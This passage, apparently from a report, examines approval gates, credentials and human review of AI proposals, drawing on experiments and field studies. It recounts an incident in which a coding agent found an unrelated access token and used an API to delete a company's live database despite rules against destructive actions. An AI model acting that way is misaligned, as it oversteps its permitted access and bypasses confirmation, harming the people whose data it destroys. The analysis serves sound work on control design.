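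The safety result rests on two errors, both made with the layers off. If the layers made no difference, both errors would still have occurred in that condition one time in four. Even a system that made unsafe changes in 11 percent of such tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 25 without one. Sohail and Haider reply that repeating those tests would not change the results, because code enforces the permission filter and the separation of workspaces. That is a good argument for those two mechanisms if the code has no bugs, but it doesn't cover wrong-client errors, the only unsafe changes the trial recorded. The system asked for clarification in 3 of the 4 ambiguous cases with the layers on and 1 of 4 with them off, and Sohail and Haider agree that whether it asks depends partly on the model.

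They also built the system they were testing and offer it as a package for other companies' applications. During the evaluation, they corrected a badly written contract after it caused five validation failures in a row, so the full system may have benefited from some tuning. The name search belongs to a contract that the application's own developers write, so an application could run the same search without the layer. This weakens their claim that only their layer can catch wrong-client errors. They used a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, to show that safety didn't depend on a strong one. A better model might have asked "which John?" without prompting, which would have narrowed the gap.

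The trial supports including a name search and a confirmation step in business software, since both are easy to add and the failure they address is plausible. It doesn't show how often such errors would occur in a real department. The person confirming each action presumably also knew what the test was supposed to produce, unlike a busy approver.

### Proposing without executing

Sohail and Haider let low-risk actions run without a person once they pass the checks. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) proposes a stricter division, based on a system he led at Apple. The system answered sales staff's questions about company data. A language model could help interpret the question and word the reply, but fixed code computed the figure. Before computing anything, the system restated the question in plain language and the user confirmed it.

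Wu extends this rule from figures to actions, so that a component that can make things up may influence which action is proposed but never which is executed. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a model that drafts a payment influences what happens once someone approves it. The rule is useful as a ban on generative components after the confirmation. If an approver confirms "pay invoice 118 to Harlow Print in full", fixed code must turn that sentence into one specific payment, without using the model to choose the amount again.

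The rule also changes how a system refuses requests. AI systems often decline when their confidence is low, but this fails when they are confident and wrong. Wu's system declined when a question fitted none of the few thousand templates its developers had written, so it didn't need to estimate its confidence. For example, if a user asks for combined sales from two classes of store and some stores belong to both, adding the two figures counts those stores twice. Wu's system asked the user to choose one class, whereas a model that writes its own queries would probably have returned a plausible total.

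This limits coverage, since the system refuses everything that nobody has written a template for. Wu reports no performance or usage figures, and his team never counted how many questions the system answered or refused, so the extent of the limitation is unknown. Suppose that one in ten of the invented department's 400 payments matched no contract, perhaps because the supplier had agreed to be paid half now and half on delivery. The clerks would have to prepare those 40 payments by hand, which at 9 minutes each would take 6 of their 30 combined hours a day.

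Wu thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile when people act on the output without checking it, when requests recur in a few forms, and when an error does more harm than a refusal. Supplier payments usually meet the last two conditions, and they meet the first when approvers are in a hurry. A request to explore why spending rose last quarter does not meet these conditions, and a more flexible tool would suit it better.

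Apple's team stopped using the strict version after about two years. They moved to a design in which a language model looks up names and dates with software tools and then writes the database query itself. Wu argues that this preserved the important part, because the database still does the arithmetic. But his comparison of the designs lists a fluent wrong answer as the new design's typical failure, which the strict version was meant to prevent. The strict version's refusals may have been a bigger problem than the paper can show.

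Wu has not built the version for actions and calls it a hypothesis. He also notes that his pattern doesn't guarantee that users will confirm carefully or that developers will write templates correctly. A contract that sends "pay in full" to the wrong account would repeat the mistake every time, although an auditor could find it by reading the code.

### Whose credentials the AI uses

Even an AI that can't reach the bank needs an identity under which to submit requests. One option is to use the identity of the person it is working for. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on shared machines that runs each agent under its user's own identity. At the start of each session, the platform issues a new access token, a kind of password for software, limited to that user. The computing facility can therefore trace every job to a person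 and hold the agent to that person's privileges.

Running an agent under an approver's identity has a serious drawback in accounts payable. Because the approver can release payments, the agent could release the ones it drafted, and the log would show the approver's name on both steps.

The alternative is to give the AI a separate account that can draft payments but never approve them. The application also records who gave the instruction, and permits an action only if both that person and the AI's account may perform it. Without the check on the person, a clerk could use the AI's account to do things that her own account forbids. Approval requires the approver's own login, which the AI must not be able to use. This arrangement fails if the approver's password or token is stored where the AI can read it.

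### Separation of duties when the preparer is an AI

Separation of duties is an accounting control that bars the party that prepares a payment from approving it. A dishonest payment then takes two people, and the approver has a chance to catch mistakes.

Software usually enforces the control by checking that the preparer and the approver have different user accounts. If the AI has its own account, any payment it drafts for an approver passes this check. An approver could therefore tell the AI to draft a €2,400 payment to a friend's company and then approve it herself, without anyone else making a decision.

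One remedy, which the control's purpose suggests, is to treat the person who instructed the AI as the preparer. The application then has to store that person's name with the proposal and keep it there if one AI passes the work to another.

| How the proposal arose | Who counts as the preparer | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk asked the AI to draft the payment | The clerk | Either approver |
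| An approver asked the AI to draft it | That approver | The other approver |
| The AI drafted it automatically from an incoming invoice | Anyone who can change the AI's instructions or the supplier records it uses | An approver who can change neither |

The automatic case, in which nobody requests the particular payment, is probably the most common in a department with 400 payments a day, and it is easy to get wrong. An approver who can edit the AI's instructions or add a supplier can cause a payment to appear and then approve it, even though she looks independent. A clerk also used to read the invoice before the approver did, and now the approver may be the only person who sees it. For large payments, the company may want a second approver to replace the clerk.

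In the hypothetical department, the two approvers can approve each other's requests, but when one is ill, the other's requests have to wait. Letting a second AI approve them wouldn't restore the control if the same person can instruct both AIs, and a second AI that reads the same forged invoice may accept it for the same reasons the first did.

In Sohail and Haider's confirmation step, the user who requests an action also confirms it, so there is no separation of duties. Her confirmation can reveal that the AI misunderstood her, but not that she is mistaken or dishonest.

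### Approval steps in three systems

That arrangement is common in current systems, judging by their builders' descriptions. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases for software developers, explains its approval features in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In Railway's dashboard, changes collect in a staging area and take effect only when the user deploys them. Railway's own AI agent places all its destructive operations there.

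| System | What waits for a person | What the person can do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Autonomy Layer | Riskier requests, and some with several steps | Confirm, remove single actions or cancel | The user who asked |
| Railway's dashboard and agent | Staged changes, including deletions | Read a before-and-after comparison, discard single changes or deploy | The user |
| PegasusAI Studio | Agent actions that change the state of the system | Grant or withhold approval | The user whose identity the agent has |

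Railway shows the approver the most, because its before-and-after comparison includes the effect of a change as well as its name. All three systems ask the person the AI is working for to approve the action, and so does Todoist when it pauses before a bulk deletion. This suits a developer removing her own test server, but a company that uses the same kind of feature for payments has to add a rule that someone else must approve them.

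Railway also lets administrators switch off certain actions for ordinary team members. Only two such policies existed when Abdelwahab wrote. Both concerned making services reachable from the public internet, and neither restricted deletion.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to manage bookings. PocketOS and Railway, which hosted the database, published accounts that agree on most of what happened.

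Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives his version in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. The volume held the live database. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Railway later recovered the data.

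Several of the steps that protect the Harlow payment were in place. The deletion command was well formed and carried a valid token, and Railway's own code executed it. But the API had no approval gate. When a user deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway required confirmation and then waited 48 hours before erasing anything. The agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately.

The permission check also allowed far too much. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. He says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Either way, a token limited to managing web addresses would have blocked the deletion before anyone had to consider approving it.

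Written instructions did not stop the agent. Crane says it had rules against unrequested destructive actions, and The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* quotes his conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The agent later listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the record of the command is much better evidence, because a language model will generate a plausible explanation when asked for one.

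A simple confirmation message might not have helped, since an agent that can send a deletion command can often also reply "yes". Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, and suggests a text message or an email. An email works only if the agent can't access the mailbox.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups. This makes an error much easier to undo, but nobody has to approve the deletion, and the data still disappear after 48 hours if nobody responds. That is level 6 of Sheridan's scale, where the machine acts unless a person objects. The delay is probably enough for a live database, because customers notice within minutes that it has gone. It would protect less against a payment to a fraudster's account, because the real supplier may not ask about the missing payment until the invoice is overdue.

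An accounts-payable department can have the same gap. Its payment screen may require an approver while its connection to the bank accepts any file that carries the right key. If the AI has access to that key, or can run an old program that does, it can send payments without approval. The check for approval has to be at the bank connection because every payment must pass through it.

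## How well people judge AI proposals

When every payment needs approval, the outcome depends on whether the approver can tell a wrong payment from a right one. Researchers have studied this ability in experiments that compare people, AI and the two together, and in the records of organisations whose staff can overrule a computer's recommendation. In the experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better.

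### Two errors and two rates

An approver can accept a wrong proposal or reject a right one. Her detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right proposals that she rejects. At the invented department's rates of 60 and 5 percent, full review produces an average of 24.4 rejections a day, of which 4.8 are justified and 19.6 are mistaken.

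About 80 percent of the approvers' rejections are mistaken, mostly because wrong payments are rare. There are 49 right payments for every wrong one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more mistaken rejections than justified ones. If a better AI made only 2 errors a day, the same approvers would stop 1.2 of them and reject 19.9 right payments, so 94 percent of their rejections would be mistaken. A manager who judged the approvers by that percentage would wrongly think they had become worse at their jobs.

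The detection rate alone is also a poor measure of ability, since an approver can stop every wrong payment by rejecting all 400. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separately measures how well people can tell two things apart and how suspicious they have to be before they act. The table uses the simplest version of the theory to show what results the approvers would get with their current ability if they were more lenient or stricter. This version assumes that the levels of suspicion raised by right and wrong payments follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

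| Approver | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Wrong payments stopped, of 8 | Right payments rejected, of 392 | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 33% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 59% |
| As now | 5% | 60% | 4.8 | 19.6 | 80% |
| Strict | 20% | 85% | 6.8 | 78.4 | 92% |

If each wrong payment that goes out loses €500 and each mistaken rejection costs €6 in clerk time, the two errors together cost about €2,690 a day with lenient approvers, €1,720 with the current ones and €1,050 with strict ones. Strict approvers are the cheapest, even though 92 percent of their rejections are mistaken. But they would also send about 85 payments a day back to the clerks, who would spend nearly 13 of their 30 hours on them, and many suppliers would have to wait for their money.

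### Automation bias

Automation bias makes people less likely to detect the AI's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes its two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an approver pays an invoice whose bank account differs from the one in the supplier's record. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no warning, as when an approver checks only the payments it flagged as unusual and misses a duplicate it didn't flag.

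In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is checking automation too little, and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both experts and novices are susceptible, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

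This is less surprising if the problem is attention. An expert approver knows what a forged invoice looks like, but that helps only if she reads the invoice, and telling her to check everything doesn't give her more time. She may learn from experience to check less, because if she accepts a payment without reading it, she is right 49 times out of 50, and she may not hear about the other one until a supplier complains weeks later. If she stops reading altogether, her detection rate falls to her false-alarm rate. An approver who rejected 5 percent of payments at random, for example, would stop 5 percent of the wrong ones.

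Working conditions affect how much people over-rely on AI proposals. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and one in which having to account for decisions to other people reduced it. A company that wants approvers to read invoices will therefore probably get better results by giving them fewer payments to review and asking them to explain some of their approvals than by sending a reminder.

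People can also rely on a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the answer, and mostly discussed algorithm aversion in predictions of the future. Checking an invoice is like diagnosis, because the bank account either belongs to the supplier or doesn't. Choosing job applicants is prediction, in which even a good model is often wrong. A company that uses AI for both might therefore find its staff approving too many payments and overruling too many hiring recommendations.

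### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence on older AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an approval gate.

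The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This measure is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for sample size. A positive *g* means people with AI did better than the comparison.

| People with AI compared with | *g* | 95 percent confidence interval |
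|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

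If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. Comparing people with and without AI is relevant when the law or a safety rule forbids the AI to act alone. When a company is free to choose, the relevant comparison is with the person or the AI working alone, whichever does better, and on average the combination did worse than that.

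Decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85 percent of the comparisons. Accepting or rejecting a payment is a decision task. In creation tasks, participants produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The average effect for creation tasks was positive, but with only 34 comparisons, the true effect could easily be zero. Editing a drafted letter to a customer is closer to a creation task than just clicking "accept" or "reject" is.

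How well people and AI did together depended more on which was stronger alone than on the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and people with AI 69 percent. In classifying bird images, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with AI 90 percent.

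In the hotel task, participants changed about 4 more of the AI's answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, they changed 17 more per 100 from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The AI got only 27 of every 100 birds wrong, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, or 63 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments didn't test this hypothesis, but it fits both results.

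### Why a person can make a good AI less accurate

Suppose the AI's answer is wrong with probability p, and the person has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f. The person corrects a share p × d of all the answers and spoils a share (1 − p) × f. On a task with two possible answers, people with AI are more accurate than the AI alone only if

d / f > (1 − p) / p

When the AI is wrong 27 percent of the time, as in the hotel and bird tasks, the person has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. When the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, the person has to be at least 49 times as likely. Reviewers therefore have to be more discerning when the AI is more accurate, even though they have fewer errors to learn from.

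The approvers in the invented department have a ratio of only 12. The AI's proposals are right 98 percent of the time. If the approvers reviewed all of them, only about 94 percent of their decisions would be right, so by this measure the company would do better without the approvers.

But accuracy gives a mistaken rejection the same weight as a payment to a fraudster. Excluding the cost of the approvers' time, their review saves money if a wrong payment costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken rejection (49 divided by 12). A wrong payment at €500 costs more than 80 times as much as a mistaken rejection at €6. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measure, and say that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. Their finding is therefore a weak argument against reviewing large payments,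 but a stronger one against reviewing decisions where the two errors do similar harm.

The average of −0.23 is also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because almost all the variation between results (97.7 percent by the usual measure) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online for small payments, few of whom would have faced the consequences of a real mistake. The comparison with the better party may also hold the combination to a slightly too demanding standard, because when two measured averages are close, the higher one is often higher partly by luck.

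### Experiments with generative AI

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older systems, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced that loss to −0.20.

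AI helped people most in tasks where it outperformed them, which were mainly decision tasks. In creation tasks, people and AI performed about equally well. This is discouraging for approval gates, because accepting or rejecting a proposal is a decision task, the type in which the person has the least to add. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this result as an idea for future experiments.

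AI agents did nearly all the work in the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check samples of the same size. That model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its 30 papers. But if 9 percent of all the papers contained such an error, a sample of 30 would still include none of them about one time in 17. The agreement with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, is a better reason to believe the main finding.

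Most of these experiments did not concern approval. They included tasks such as writing and studying with AI, and they measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Peer review also delayed their publication, so many presumably tested models that companies have since replaced. If newer models perform better alone, people working with AI now have a higher standard to meet.

Anthropic's study of seeded dangerous commands is closer to an approval gate, because its testers accepted or rejected a coding agent's actions. If they had reviewed just the commands that the screening model let through, they would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to about 89.6 percent. The model was far better than the testers at catching these commands. People with more at stake and better information might do much better than the testers did.

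### Overrides in working organisations

The field studies below use records from real workplaces to show what happens when people have that information and when they only believe they do. All of the studies concern predictive software from before 2020, so they are historical evidence about how people use discretion, not a guide to how accurate current AI is.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter care or be reported again. If the predicted risk of entering care was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. A technical fault then fed wrong values, often zeros,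 into the calculation, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

The screeners followed the tool less often when it was wrong. Of all cases the tool marked as mandatory to investigate, they sent 66 percent for investigation, but they sent only 57 percent of those it should not have marked. They did better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Social workers then accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, but only 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range. The screeners were therefore probably responding to real problems in the families.

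The screeners had information that the faulty calculation lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether later recruits would do as well.

The study doesn't prove that the screeners noticed the errors. A screener who ignored the score and decided from the records would also have agreed more closely with the corrected score than with the faulty one, because the corrected score came from the same records. The screeners did not ignore the tool entirely, since the share of the highest-risk cases that they sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 percent after it arrived. But the result may be due as much to their continued assessment of cases for themselves as to any skill at spotting bad scores. In accounts payable, an approver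 would do the equivalent by looking at the invoice and the supplier's record before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Hiring managers did worse with their discretion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The median worker in these jobs left after 99 days, so the researchers used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire. Introducing the test increased workers' time in the job by about 25 percent.

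To find out whether overruling the test helped, Hoffman and colleagues modelled the value that a manager places on an applicant as

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the applicant's value to the company, b is anything else that the manager likes about the applicant, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight on b. Managers know b and have a rough private impression of a, for example from an interview. If k is 0, they overrule the test only when their impression is informative enough to outweigh it, so managers who overrule it more often should make better hires. If k is large, they should make worse ones. The b term can also represent honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in an interview.

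For each applicant a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. They then divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with those applicants. For example, suppose three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. Two greens go without a job, so the yellow hire counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is a third.

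Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. When managers hired a red applicant first and a better-rated applicant from the same pool later, the green hires stayed about 14 percent longer than the red ones, and the yellow hires about 12 percent longer. Managers who made more exceptions don't seem to have gained productivity in exchange for these shorter stays, since their hires were not noticeably more productive in the companies that recorded output per hour.

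This is evidence that many overrides were mistakes, but it doesn't show that every manager should follow the test. The researchers could not see job offers, so in some apparent exceptions, the green applicants may have turned the job down. They controlled for the local job market and the mix of applicants, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. These recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their impressions were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues expect private judgment to be more useful in complex jobs, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures missed.

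Demand planning falls between these two cases. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software produced a statistical sales forecast for each product. Sales, marketing, production and forecasting staff then met and could change it in light of information such as a coming promotion. The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts, and the retailer changed 8 percent in one product group and 14 percent in another.

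*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that when planners raised a forecast, they were much less likely to improve its accuracy than when they lowered it, and more often changed it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. The manufacturers' upward changes were also larger, averaging 58 percent of the original forecast compared with 22 percent for downward changes. The people in the meeting may have had reasons to hope for high sales, or to please someone who did. The paper cites an earlier study of a multinational in which 92 percent of forecasters thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

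In earlier experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people tended to improve a forecast when they had reliable information about an event missing from the software's data, such as a sales promotion. Without such information, they often changed the forecast anyway because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, participants kept changing forecasts even while the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

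| Setting | What the person could know that the software didn't | How overrides turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare screening | The call, and correct records behind a faulty score | More common when the score was wrong |
| Hiring for service jobs | Impressions from interviews and CVs | Managers who overruled more made worse hires |
| Demand forecasting | Promotions and other coming events | Lowering a forecast helped more often than raising it |

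Private information accounts for much of this difference. The screeners could consult facts that bore directly on the risk. Planners sometimes knew of a real event, but sometimes only hoped for one. Recruiters had impressions that felt informative, but later results suggest they were often misleading. Everyone who overrules a computer presumably believes they have information it lacks, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that an override is right. It is more useful to ask whether the reviewer can name the fact that the AI lacked.

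### When review adds accuracy

Human review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer can check the proposal against something outside the AI's own record. Li and colleagues describe a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Finding the error required comparing the quotation with the judgment itself, and it came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

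Phoning a supplier can be a much better use of an approver's time than reading the invoice, even though it costs over three times as much. Suppose that one in 200 payments to recently changed bank accounts is a fraud that looks exactly like a genuine change. An approver who only reads the invoice would stop about 5 percent of these frauds, the same share as of genuine changes. At €4 a review, reading is worth the cost only if the average fraud loses the company more than €16,000. A call to the supplier's established number takes, say, 10 minutes and costs about €13. If it always exposes the fraud, calling is worth the cost as long as the average loss is more than about €2,670.

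Review can also add accuracy when the person is better at the task, as the participants were with birds. This advantage will probably shrink as AI improves, and companies should test for it on their own work. A person who was better than the AI at matching invoices two years ago may not be now, though she may still be better at noticing when a regular supplier sends an invoice in August for the first time.

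If an approver has no extra information and isn't better at the task than the AI, accuracy is a poor reason to require her approval. A company may still want someone to be answerable for refusing an insurance claim, or may think that a rejected job applicant deserves a person's consideration. These reasons can hold even if the person doesn't outperform the AI, but they don't make her decisions more accurate. An insurer that relies on them should measure how many valid claims its reviewers refuse and how many of the AI's wrong refusals they approve, and compare both with what the AI would have done alone. If the reviewers do worse, having a person decide harms claimants, and the insurer has to judge whether accountability justifies that harm.

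## How drafts, rankings and explanations change the decision

How well an approver judges a payment also depends on how the AI presents it. A draft gives her a starting point, and a ranking affects which items she looks at. A recommendation gives her an answer to agree with. An explanation gives her reasons to agree, but those reasons may not help her check whether the answer is right. Most experiments on these effects used online participants and artificial tasks.

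### Drafts

A person who receives a draft edits it instead of starting from the facts. She is more likely to fix what looks wrong than to notice what the draft leaves out. Suppose the AI drafts a letter telling a supplier that the company won't pay because the goods arrived late. The approver may soften the tone and correct the date without asking whether the contract allows the company to withhold payment for lateness.

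*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions make people examine a draft more critically. In five writing tasks, 214 online participants received an AI's plan of the steps it would take and the draft it had written. The researchers had put errors into the AI's work in three of the tasks. Before giving their final verdict, 45 participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another 50 considered how the result would change if a step were different, 59 did both, and 60 answered no questions.

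Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance (accepting the AI's output when it is wrong) the most, but their evidence is contradictory. People who answered those questions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered none. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions more than halved the odds of a correct verdict. In that analysis, faulty drafts also appear easier to judge than sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Until this is resolved, the study is a poor reason to add such questions to an approval screen. It also can't show how much a draft influences people, because every participant received one.

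Before opening the draft, the approver could list what the letter has to establish. This is a reasonable precaution, though this experiment did not test it. It takes time, so it suits a letter about a refused claim better than a routine reminder.

### Rankings

A ranking saves time because people can read the top few items and ignore the rest. If the AI shows three purchase orders that might match an invoice and the right one is ranked fourth, the approver may choose the best of the three without suspecting that a better match exists.

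An incomplete list can strongly affect a decision, as an experiment with photographs of meals shows. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, a simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient, so it left the ingredient off its list and recommended replacing a different one. Participants could still see the right ingredient in the photograph and choose it from the menu. On these questions, people working without AI found it 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation.

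The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the incomplete list from the effect of the recommendation that came with it. The AI also ranked its suggested replacements, but the researchers did not test whether the order mattered.

One possible remedy is to state how many items the list leaves out and let the approver search all of them. Another is to add a few lower-ranked items at random, without marking them. Suppose a recruiter reads only the 20 applicants whom the AI ranks highest, and one in ten of the others deserves an interview. Five random additions would include at least one such applicant about 41 percent of the time. Over many vacancies, the company could use these additions to estimate how many good applicants the ranking hides.

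### Recommendations, and deciding before seeing them

Agreeing with a recommendation takes less effort than working out an answer, which is one reason for automation bias. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick judgment and push the person to think. Doctors have used them for years, for example when they must rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs in the meal experiment. In the first, participants chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines the three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

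| Result | No AI | AI's suggestion and explanation | The same with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Agreement that "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than people without AI. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67 percent of the time with a forcing step and 72 percent without one. The steps therefore seem to have made people somewhat more reluctant to follow the AI's suggestions, good or bad.

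Participants rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing step. They also trusted and liked it slightly less, although those two differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the systems they trusted and liked less. A company that asks its approvers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one on which they miss the most errors.

The benefit may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy demanding thought. A fully correct answer had both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the half who enjoy demanding thought more, and from 3 to 6 percent in the other half, a rise that could be chance. But the two halves improved almost equally at finding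 the right ingredient, so the difference between them may be small.

The paper doesn't report how long people took to decide. In the invented department, a 30-second wait on each of the 250 reviews would add just over 2 hours a day, leaving time for only about 8 of the 50 random checks.

At €80 an hour, the wait costs €0.67. If an error would lose €5,000, the wait pays for itself if it raises the detection rate by at least 0.7 percentage points and doesn't cause more mistaken rejections. At the €333 threshold, it must raise the rate by 10 points. A forcing step is therefore much easier to justify for the largest payments than for all payments.

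The experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple wait, but deciding first leaves a record of what the approver thought before she saw the AI's answer, so the company can later compare the two. For a payment, she could read the invoice and enter the amount and the last four digits of the account before the AI's version appears. This would catch an invoice that the AI had misread, but not a forged one.

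### Explanations that raise agreement

If an explanation is persuasive whether or not the AI's answer is right, it will make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in two of three tasks. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always following the AI would not be the best strategy. Participants with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

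On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 percent of the time. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. But on book reviews, highlighting the phrases behind the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious enough for people to learn to rely on it less.

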